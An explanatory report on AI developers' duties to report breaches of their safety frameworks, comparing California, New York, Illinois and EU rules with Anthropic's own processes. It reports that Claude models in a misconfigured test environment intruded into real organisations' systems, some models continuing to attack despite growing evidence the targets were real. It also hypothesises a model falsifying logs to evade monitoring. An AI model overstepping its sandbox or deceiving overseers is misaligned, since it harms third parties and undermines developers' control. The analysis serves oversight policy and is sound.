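# When AI developers should report breaches of their own safety commitments: thresholds and timing

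## What is a breach of a safety commitment, and what must a reporting rule decide?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what protections it will add when the tests find them. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write a safety framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had published one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

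Developers sometimes fail to do what they promised. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly and had done worst at securing model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model. A regulator who wants to hear about such failures needs a reporting rule that specifies how sure a developer must be that it has broken a promise, how bad the failure must be, how long the developer has to report it, and when that period starts.

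### What developers promise

Most frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. The developer names a level of capability in advance and promises particular safeguards if a model reaches it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical company, gives a concrete example. Its threshold for cyberattacks is a model that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing a model above that threshold, the company must protect the weights well enough to stop most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use, and filter harmful requests and answers.

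Developers also make promises about timing and who is responsible. In METR's count, nine of the twelve companies commit to a schedule for evaluations (tests of what a model can do), and nine set capability thresholds. Eleven promise to secure model weights. All twelve promise some safeguards on released models and some internal or external oversight.

These counts record whether a topic appears, but the wording of the commitments varies a good deal. xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to see how a company could breach a commitment worded that way. Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they leave room for judgement. A developer with a vaguer framework will have fewer breaches to report, regardless of how it behaves.

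Developers also change their commitments. Anthropic (2023) released its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, rewrote it completely in February 2026 and revised it three more times by the end of May. Anyone judging a breach has to know which version was in force when the alleged breach occurred. This matters more now that California requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish.

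### Breaches, incidents and near misses

Non-compliance, or a breach, is a developer's failure to do what it promised in its own framework, whether or not harm follows. Anthropic reported some mild examples of its own in October 2024. It had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval to six months. A developer can also know exactly what it did and still be unsure whether it broke a promise, because the wording may be ambiguous. For example, Anthropic reported that it had replaced some test tasks, and one clause could be read as requiring a change to the policy as well.

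A safety incident is an event in which a model or its security fails in a way that causes or threatens harm, whether or not anyone had made a promise about it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a clear example. The company gave its Claude models hacking exercises in an environment it believed was sealed. A misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

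A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters were off for the contractors who rate and test its models, affecting about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The same setting also disabled logging. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was troubled more by the duration and scale of such mistakes than by the mistake itself.

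Another failure on the same contractor platforms looks like both a breach and an incident. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that let them use models outside their assigned work. Anthropic closed the route the same day, and nobody had taken weights or customer data. The models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which was available to the contractors without biological filters for about two weeks. The unauthorised access was a security failure, and therefore an incident. The missing filters were also a breach if Anthropic's promise of safeguards for models of that capability covers contractors. Whether the eleven-month lapse was a breach depends on the same condition.

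A regulator who asks only about incidents will not hear of the late evaluations of 2024, and one who asks only about breaches will miss the three intrusions unless the developer had made a commitment about isolating its test environments. Both requests tend to leave out near misses. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, take their test of a serious incident from the OECD, whose definition requires an outcome such as death, serious harm to health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They cite an earlier finding that neither California's law nor the EU's requires reports of near misses or provides a way to add up related events that are each too small to count.

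### The parts of a reporting duty

A reporting duty breaks down into eight choices.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle |
|---|---|
| Subject | Breaches of the framework, safety incidents, near misses, or a mixture |
| Evidential threshold | Whether suspicion is enough, or the developer may wait for reasonable belief or a confirmed finding |
| Seriousness filter | Which failures are too minor to report, often by a word such as "material" or "significant" |
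| Clock start | Occurrence, detection, awareness, or the end of an investigation |
| Deadline | Hours, days, or the date of the next scheduled report |
| Recipient | A regulator, a government testing body, other developers, the public |
| Content | A bare notice, or an account of cause, effects and remedy |
| Follow-up | What the developer must add later, and what the recipient must do with the report |

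The subject, evidential threshold and seriousness filter together make up the trigger, which is the set of facts that brings the duty to report into force. A duty with a trigger and a deadline of hours or days requires expedited reports. Periodic reports instead come on fixed dates and cover everything in the period.

The choices constrain one another. A developer that must report within 24 hours cannot also explain the cause, so short deadlines usually go with staged reporting, in which a brief early notice is followed by fuller accounts. The content of a report also depends on who receives it. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that developers share commercially sensitive details of how a model was developed only with governments, but share information on risks, harms and safeguards with independent experts and other reporting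 developers as well. Reports would also cover circumstances in which a company's security or review procedures "were not effective or were not adopted", which comes close to a duty to report breaches. They add that a government body needs the security to keep such reports secret, the expertise to understand them and the legal authority to act.

### How sure, and counted from when

Evidence of a breach usually builds up gradually. Suspicion means someone has seen a possible sign of a breach, which may still have an innocent explanation. Reasonable belief means a careful person who knew the evidence would think a breach probable. A confirmed finding means the developer has checked and concluded that a breach happened.

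Anthropic's discovery of intrusions by its models shows how a developer can move from suspecting an incident to establishing that it happened. The company began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. That day, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber evaluations. By 24 July it had identified all three intrusions. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July.

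If a rule had given Anthropic ten days to report, the due date would have varied by more than four months depending on when the ten days started. The report would have been due on 2 August if they started at first suspicion and on 3 August if they started at the confirmed finding, so the evidential threshold makes a difference of one day. The earliest intrusion dates from April, so if the ten days started when it occurred, the report would have been due by 10 May at the latest. If they started when Anthropic finished its own analysis of the causes, which it published on 9 September, the report would have been due on 19 September.

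The gap is longer still for a fourth intrusion, which happened in January 2026 and was missed by the July search. Anthropic found the transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, and Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September. A ten-day deadline counted from occurrence would have passed by 10 February at the latest, months before the company knew there was anything to report.

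What the developer has confirmed also matters. On 30 July Anthropic attributed the intrusions mainly to operational failure. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, and the models' written reasoning suggested that they took the real internet for part of it. In September the company withdrew much of that explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original transcripts, varying the evidence that the target was real. Mythos 5 kept attacking even as that evidence became clearer, and stopped only when it was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and says that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. Anthropic's first report was accurate about the break-ins but too confident about their cause, which is a reason to ask developers to report what happened first and explain the cause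 later.

### Three sample breaches

Real cases rarely come with a full record of who knew what on which day, so three invented cases will help compare rules. Each involves a developer with a framework much like METR's specimen. Day 1 is the day an employee first notices something.

**(a) The missed evaluation.** The developer promised to run a full set of biological-weapons tests on every new model before release. It released a model three weeks before day 1.

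**(b) The lapsed control.** The developer promised that nobody could copy model weights without a second person's approval and a log entry. A software update switched off the approval step and part of the logging.

**(c) The crossed threshold.** The developer promised identity checks and misuse monitoring before releasing any model that solves at least half of a set of eight-hour hacking challenges. Two months before day 1, it released a model that had solved 35% of the challenges, without either safeguard.

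| | Day 1 | Day 10 | Day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Missed evaluation | An employee compiling results finds none for the released version, only for an earlier one | The testing team confirms that nobody ran the tests; the company's lawyers disagree on whether an exemption for similar models applies | The lawyers agree that it did not apply; the developer has run the tests late, and the model scores well below the threshold |
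| (b) Lapsed control | An audit shows that the approval step has been off for 21 days; engineers restore it within hours | Surviving logs cover 15 of the 21 days and show no unexplained copying | An outside security firm finds no sign of theft but cannot rule it out for the six days without logs |
| (c) Crossed threshold | A tester tries a new prompting method, and the model solves 11 of 20 challenges (55%) | A larger run gives 52 of 100 (52%); the model stays on sale without the safeguards | The full run gives 232 of 400 (58%); the developer concludes that the model was over the line at release, and adds the safeguards |

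The developer is uncertain about different things in each case. With the lapsed control, it knows on day 1 that it breached its commitment, but it never learns how serious the breach was. With the missed evaluation, it has established by day 10 that it missed the evaluation, but it still needs its lawyers to determine whether that was a breach and the late tests to show whether it was harmless.

In the threshold case, the doubt is statistical. Eleven successes in 20 attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74% for the true success rate. After 100 attempts the interval is 42% to 62%, which still includes the threshold. The interval is entirely above the threshold only after 400 attempts, when it is 53% to 63%, and customers use the model without the promised checks throughout this testing.

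### Who holds the evidence

In all three cases the developer's own staff find the first sign, and the developer decides who else hears of it. The same was true of the real intrusions. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything. The outside firm that built the test environment hadn't either. The office of US Representative Casar later asked Anthropic what period its search had covered and whether it could affirm that these three incidents were the only ones. Only Anthropic had the transcripts needed to answer, and the answer to the second question turned out to be no.

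Outsiders sometimes have their own evidence. An outside tip revealed the stolen API key, and Schwab and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents in ten of its own evaluation runs. But those events affected other organizations' systems or happened in their tests. When a developer skips a test, there is no victim or log entry, and the employee who notices the gap may be several levels of management away from anyone who would tell a regulator.

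Developers can also be unaware of their own lapses. In February 2026, while the contractors' filters were still off, Anthropic published a report that rated the risk from its models very low. It had not considered that risk could arise on the contractor platforms, and it has since corrected the rating to low.

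## What do AI laws and codes require today?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain safety incidents within days, but none requires a developer to report promptly that it has broken its own safety framework. Illinois and the EU come closest. Illinois will require an outside auditor to describe a large developer's material breaches every year from 2028. In the EU, a developer that has signed the official code of practice must list its breaches at least once a year, but it doesn't have to share the list unless the regulator asks.

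### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the full text. The law covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on large frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

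A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If it doesn't, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Failing to follow the framework is therefore illegal even if nobody is hurt. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to face it.

The duty to report is much narrower. It covers only critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

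- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

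SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

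Deception is the only incident on SB 53's list that a developer can be required to report before any harm has happened. If thieves copied a model's weights but had not yet hurt anyone with them, the developer would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. The law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also counts weight theft that damages property. For deception, suppose a model doing ordinary coding work for its developer falsified a log to get past the monitoring. The developer would have to report it if the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

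The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The office's reporting form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend its report later but doesn't have to, so the state may never receive an account of the cause.

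SB 53 doesn't define discovery, so it is unclear how much evidence a developer must have before the reporting deadline starts to run. A developer might discover an incident when an engineer first sees the falsified log, or only when the company concludes that the log demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Reaching that conclusion takes judgement and could take weeks of investigation. A cautious company would count from when the engineer saw the log, but one that wanted more time could argue that it hadn't discovered a critical safety incident until it finished investigating.

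Every three months, large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, such as using an unreleased model to write the company's own code. They can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing. These summaries could reveal a breach if the assessment discussed one, but developers are not required to include breaches, and a missed evaluation of a publicly released model would normally fall outside the summaries' scope.

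SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new model, summarising the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, their results, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. The developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, again with a penalty of up to $1 million, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that knows of a breach therefore can't claim full compliance, but the law doesn't require it to report the breach to the state or to correct an honest claim that later proves wrong.

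Developers have a reason not to admit a breach, since the admission is evidence for a penalty. SB 53 has no safe harbour (a rule that reduces or removes the penalty for a developer that reports in time and in good faith).

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide to these laws for staff at AI companies, describes it as quite similar to California's SB 53, except that it requires faster reports and more detailed frameworks.

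The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), as revised in April 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state office that administers the Act. A developer has 72 hours from when it determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours of discovery, the same rule as California's.

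The reasonable-belief test closes much of the gap that California leaves around discovery. It depends on the facts the developer has learned, so a company that has learned enough can't postpone the deadline by declining to draw the conclusion. The section joins this test to a formal determination with "or", but doesn't specify which date governs when a developer first has grounds for belief and later makes a determination. The earlier date is the more natural reading, because the reasonable-belief test would have no effect if the developer could always wait for its own determination.

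The difference can be large. Suppose an engineer finds the falsified log on day 1, the team has enough evidence by day 5 for a reasonable belief that the incident qualifies, and a formal review confirms this on day 30. New York's report would be due on day 8. California's would be due on day 16 if "discovery" means when the engineer found the log, or on day 45 if it means when the review ended.

New York also requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. A developer that wants a different schedule needs the office's agreement, whereas in California it only has to notify the state. The reporting section itself sets no penalty and doesn't mention breaches of a developer's framework.

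Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which was modelled on the Californian and New York laws, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). The House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no changes after the Senate's own amendments. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework and comply with it starts a year later.

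The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses California's four kinds of critical safety incident and New York's 72-hour deadline. The 72 hours start when a developer learns of facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Illinois dropped the alternative of starting them at a formal determination, which removes the ambiguity about which date counts. Developers must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. The Act also keeps the 24-hour rule and the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use.

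Illinois adds an audit requirement. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has met its obligations on frameworks, transparency and truthful statements. These obligations include following its own framework, so the auditor has to look for breaches whether or not they caused harm. The auditor must get all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

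The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, explain them and recommend improvements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the report must explain "each deviation" if the developer has not substantially complied. The Act is less clear, because it requires a description of "material deviations" and then an explanation of "any deviation", which could mean only the material ones or every deviation. On the narrower reading, the report could leave out an evaluation that ran three days late. On either reading, the auditor makes the judgement, so a developer can't keep a breach out of the report simply by calling it minor.

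The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report, with a summary, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General within 30 days of receiving the report. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. If a developer broke its framework in January 2028 and its auditor began work in December, the state might not read about the breach until early 2029.

In Illinois, only large developers face civil penalties for failing to report an incident, hire an auditor or follow their framework. The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. SB 53 also limits its penalties to large developers. In both states, smaller frontier developers must still report critical safety incidents, but they owe no civil penalty under these provisions if they fail to.

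All three states let a developer comply with a future federal reporting standard instead of the state's own, if the state has designated the federal standard as at least equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out that Illinois also requires equivalence on risk mitigation and independent audits. A federal rule that covers only incidents therefore couldn't replace the Illinois audit. In New York, a developer that followed the federal standard would still have to send the state a copy of each incident report.

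### The EU's deadlines for serious incidents

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Kodama and Chen, these duties apply to a company that has used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office, which supervises these models, grants it a waiver. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns those duties into detailed commitments. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed the chapter, while Meta declined. A developer that doesn't sign must show the European Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information.

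The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission could not enforce them until a year later, when it gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

A signatory must report a serious incident to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on the harm in which its model was involved:

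| Harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

This list is much broader than California's. In the EU, an incident is reportable if an unauthorised person takes the weights or a model copies its own weights out of secure storage, even if no one is injured. Serious harm to one person's mental health can also qualify, even without a catastrophic risk. But every item requires that something bad has happened, so a developer that skips an evaluation has no serious incident to report.

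The code's deadlines apply if the model's involvement led to the harm, or if the developer establishes or suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. This covers only suspicions about the link between the model and the harm. If the developer suspects that an intruder might have taken the weights but has no sign that anyone did, the deadlines probably don't apply. It is less clear when the time limit starts. The code says it starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident, and a developer that only suspects involvement could argue that it isn't yet aware. The sensible interpretation is that the time limit starts once the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right, because otherwise a suspicion would create a duty to report with no deadline.

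Developers report in stages. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the developer's response, and any response it recommends to the authorities. The developer answers to the best of its knowledge and records what it doesn't yet know. Until the incident is resolved, it sends an update at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis. Reporting in stages suits cases like Anthropic's intrusions, where the company later revised its account of the cause. The code's preamble states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't promise lower penalties.

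Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own, but the AI Office may still learn about them through other reports. When a developer reports a serious incident, it must include any related patterns it has detected, and the code gives data on near misses as an example. A developer can also be required to revise a model's risk report, which the office already has, because of near misses.

### The EU's yearly list of breaches

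Under the EU code, a signatory must carry out the measures in its own framework, so breaking the framework also breaks the code. The signatory must assess its framework at least every 12 months, counted from the model's release. For a model released in August 2025, the first assessment would have been due by August 2026.

That assessment covers whether the framework is still adequate and whether the developer has adhered to it. The part on adherence must include any instances of non-adherence since the last assessment and the reasons for them. The code's glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so a developer can't leave this list out. The list must cover every breach, even if it was minor and harmed no one, so it includes an evaluation that ran three days late as well as one that never happened. If the breaches create a risk of further ones, the developer must also write a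 plan to put things right.

The developer must conduct the assessment sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its adherence "has been or will be materially undermined". This resembles a well-designed trigger for reporting breaches, because it requires reasonable grounds for the belief and the word "materially" excludes minor breaches. But the code doesn't specify a number of days for completing the early assessment.

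The code also has no provision for sending the assessment to anyone outside the company. The developer must give the AI Office its framework, and any update, within five business days of confirming it internally. It must also send its Model Reports, the documents that justify releasing each model. Neither duty covers the assessment, so under these provisions the developer must record breaches internally but need not report them.

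The AI Office can probably obtain the record of a framework assessment by asking for it. Signatories must keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation, so that they can show on request that they have adhered to the code. The glossary counts the commitments on the framework as "governance mitigations", a form of risk mitigation, so the office has a good argument that this duty covers framework assessments. It has been able to enforce such requests since August 2026. But it may not know to ask, because the code doesn't require developers to tell it when an assessment finds breaches.

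The office will learn of some breaches through changes to a developer's framework. After an assessment, the developer must update its framework where appropriate and attach a changelog explaining how and why. If a company missed its three-month testing interval and responded by lengthening the interval to six months, as Anthropic did in 2024, it would have to explain the change in the changelog and would probably mention the missed deadline. A company that instead kept the interval and hired more testers would have no update to send, so the office would be less likely to learn of its breach.

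Model Reports are another route, and the only one by which a regulator can learn of a harmless breach without waiting for a yearly review. A Model Report must explain why the model's risks are acceptable. If the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification "has been materially undermined", it must revise the report within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of those grounds. It then has five business days to give the office the confirmed revision. For its most capable models, it must in any case provide an updated report every six months, unless the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, a more capable model is coming within a month, or the model is no riskier than one already assessed as safe. These updates all concern the risk from the model, so a breach that leaves the risk unchanged needn't appear in them.

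### Must a developer report a breach that has caused no harm?

The three invented cases from the previous section show how far these duties reach. In each, we assume that the developer is large and has signed the EU code, and that the Illinois audit requirement is already in force.

No incident rule covers the missed evaluation, because nobody has been hurt and the model has deceived no one. In California, the developer may have stated in its transparency report that it ran the full set of biological-weapons tests before release. It is protected if it reasonably believed that at the time. From day 10 it knows that nobody ran the tests, so it couldn't safely repeat the claim, but it could stay silent. In the EU, the developer must include the breach in its next yearly list. The AI Office might notice sooner, because the Model Report must contain all relevant evaluation results, and these would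 come from an earlier version of the model. In Illinois, the auditor would decide whether the lapse was material, and the developer could cite the late tests, in which the model scored well below the threshold.

In the case of the lapsed control, it is unclear whether anyone copied the weights during the six days without logs. California and Illinois wouldn't require a report even if theft were proven, unless death, injury or a catastrophe followed. Under the EU code, proof of theft would start a five-day reporting deadline, but an outside firm's inability to rule theft out is weaker than suspecting it with reasonable likelihood. Three weeks without the approval step probably did materially undermine adherence to the framework, so the developer should bring its EU assessment forward. The result would stay inside the company unless the AI Office asked for it. An Illinois auditor would probably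 call this deviation material and describe it, perhaps a year after engineers had restored the control.

The EU code has the most effect in the case of the crossed threshold. If the Model Report relied on the original 35% score to justify releasing the model without identity checks, the developer arguably has reasonable grounds on day 1 to think that justification is undermined, and by day 10 this would be hard to deny. Once it has such grounds, it must revise the report and give it to the AI Office. But a company that waited for the full run on day 40 could claim that this was a reasonable time. In the three American states, no incident rule would apply during those 40 days.

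| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | In force since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| **Trigger for an expedited report** | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, as in California | Serious incident involving the developer's model |
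| **Evidential threshold** | "Discovering", undefined | Determination or reasonable belief | Reasonable belief | Model's causal role established or suspected with reasonable likelihood |
| **Clock start** | Discovery | Determination, or learning the facts that support the belief | Learning the facts that support the belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; updates every four weeks; final report 60 days after resolution |
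| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for imminent risk | State office administering the Act; another suitable authority for imminent risk | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; another suitable authority for imminent risk | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| **Periodic duties** | Three-monthly summaries of internal-use risk | Three-monthly summaries of internal-use risk | Three-monthly summaries of internal-use risk; yearly independent audit | Six-monthly Model Reports for top models, with exceptions; yearly framework assessment, kept by the developer |
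| **Penalty or enforcement** | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | None set in the reporting section | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation, large developers only | Information requests, access to models, recalls |
| **Must the developer report a harmless breach of its framework?** | No | No | Not as an incident; from 2028 it must pass on an audit report describing material breaches | It must list every breach at least yearly, but needn't send the list unless asked; it must revise the Model Report if the breach undermines the case for release |

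## What have developers promised to report?

The law does not require developers to disclose most harmless breaches outside the company, so outsiders depend largely on what developers have voluntarily promised to report. Anthropic has published a process for handling suspected breaches of its own framework, and OpenAI has published one for handling misbehaving models. Neither process commits the company to telling a government that it has broken its framework, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have promised less.

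### Reporting a breach inside Anthropic

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lets staff report "potential noncompliance" by name or anonymously, so they need only suspect a breach.

Anthropic sets out the details in a separate document, which it first published in December 2025 without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). AIWI campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, and at the time four of the six major developers it tracked had not. Anthropic wrote the document for employees and board members, though it also seems to cover research partners and outside evaluators. It applies only to breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic deals with lawbreaking and other misconduct under other policies, which it had not made public at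 the time.

In March 2026 Anthropic posted an update that lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. That should help in cases like the missed evaluation, where even the company's lawyers disagreed at first about whether an exemption applied.

Under the 2025 document, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer. The current policy gives staff more choice. They must be able to go to at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer, and if the complaint is about the officer, they must also be able to go to a board member. The officer also decides what the policy means and approves the development and release of models, so an employee who thinks a release broke the policy might otherwise have to complain to the person who approved it.

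Anthropic promises to investigate each report promptly, correct any breach it confirms and document its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not. A suspicion is enough to start the process, but the board gets prompt notice only if the company has substantiated the report and the breach involves a material safety risk. If an employee raised a grave but unproven concern the day after a quarterly update, the board might not hear of it for three months unless management chose to tell it sooner.

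This process doesn't require Anthropic to tell anyone outside the company about a breach. Anthropic says it "may" also notify the public of a confirmed breach that carries a material safety risk. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. It doesn't promise to publish the result, though Illinois will require publication for the audits it mandates from 2028. Anthropic does promise not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, so a breach could become known without the company's consent.

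Anthropic made one promise to government in its 2025 policy, which was to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than those of its second safety level. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded this promise in November 2025. The promise concerned what a model could do, so it would not have covered a breach. The governance commitments in the current policy include no such promise. Anthropic says it handles legal requirements beyond the policy in separate documents, so it may still have procedures for the reports that California and the EU require.

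### What goes into a Risk Report

Outsiders are more likely to learn of a lapse from Anthropic's Risk Reports, which the company introduced in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy. Anthropic promises to publish one every three to six months, assessing the risks from all its publicly released models and from unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's safeguards. The company commits either to keep its practices consistent with that description or to track and report "noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report. The next report must cover even temporary deviations and explain how they affected the level of risk. This commitment should cover case (b), the lapsed control, if the previous report described the approval step and Anthropic considered a 21-day lapse noteworthy.

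The promise is weaker for other kinds of breach. Anthropic compares its conduct with the safeguards it last described, so the comparison could miss a lapse in something it never described. A late evaluation is a testing failure, and the company could reasonably say that no safeguard had changed. The report must include evaluation results for each model it covers, so a careful reader might notice missing tests, but Anthropic wouldn't have to call them a breach.

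Anthropic has been stricter about its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments. It must disclose any failure to meet one of those goals, but public notice of a serious confirmed breach is optional unless the breach also shows up as a change in safeguards.

Under this schedule, the public might wait nearly seven months to learn that a safeguard had failed, even if the company noticed at once. Each report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication, so a failure the day after that date might not appear until the next report, six months after the last one. Anthropic also promises some analyses between Risk Reports, but only for significantly more capable or riskier models.

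Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report, and the company may redact it for reasons such as trade secrets, privacy or public safety. The company must disclose that it has redacted text and aim to explain why briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so many people inside the company could object to a misleading omission.

Anthropic must arrange an outside review only in limited circumstances. A review is required if a report covers models that Anthropic has concluded can automate AI research to a specified degree and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also demand one. The Next Web noted that it had not done so as of August.

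METR did examine one part of the August report, with access to a private version and other internal data. It published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 83 days after Anthropic published the report. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Several of Anthropic's duties begin only when the company itself determines that a model meets some test, and well-informed people can disagree about whether it does.

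### The lapses Anthropic has published

Anthropic has disclosed breaches and possible breaches that no incident law obliged it to report, though sometimes long after they happened.

Anthropic published its first list on 15 October 2024, in a review of the policy's first year. Besides the late evaluations, the missing elicitation techniques and the replaced test tasks, it reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish a safety buffer mentioned in the policy. The buffer was meant to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. Anthropic didn't date the lapses, but the policy had taken effect on 19 September 2023, so it must have reported each one within about 13 months.

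A new version of the policy took effect on the day of that disclosure, with the longer interval between evaluations and a more general requirement in place of the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said that the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and that nobody could yet estimate such a buffer with confidence. But readers did not learn that Anthropic had missed the earlier requirements until it had relaxed them, so they had no chance to argue that the company should meet them instead.

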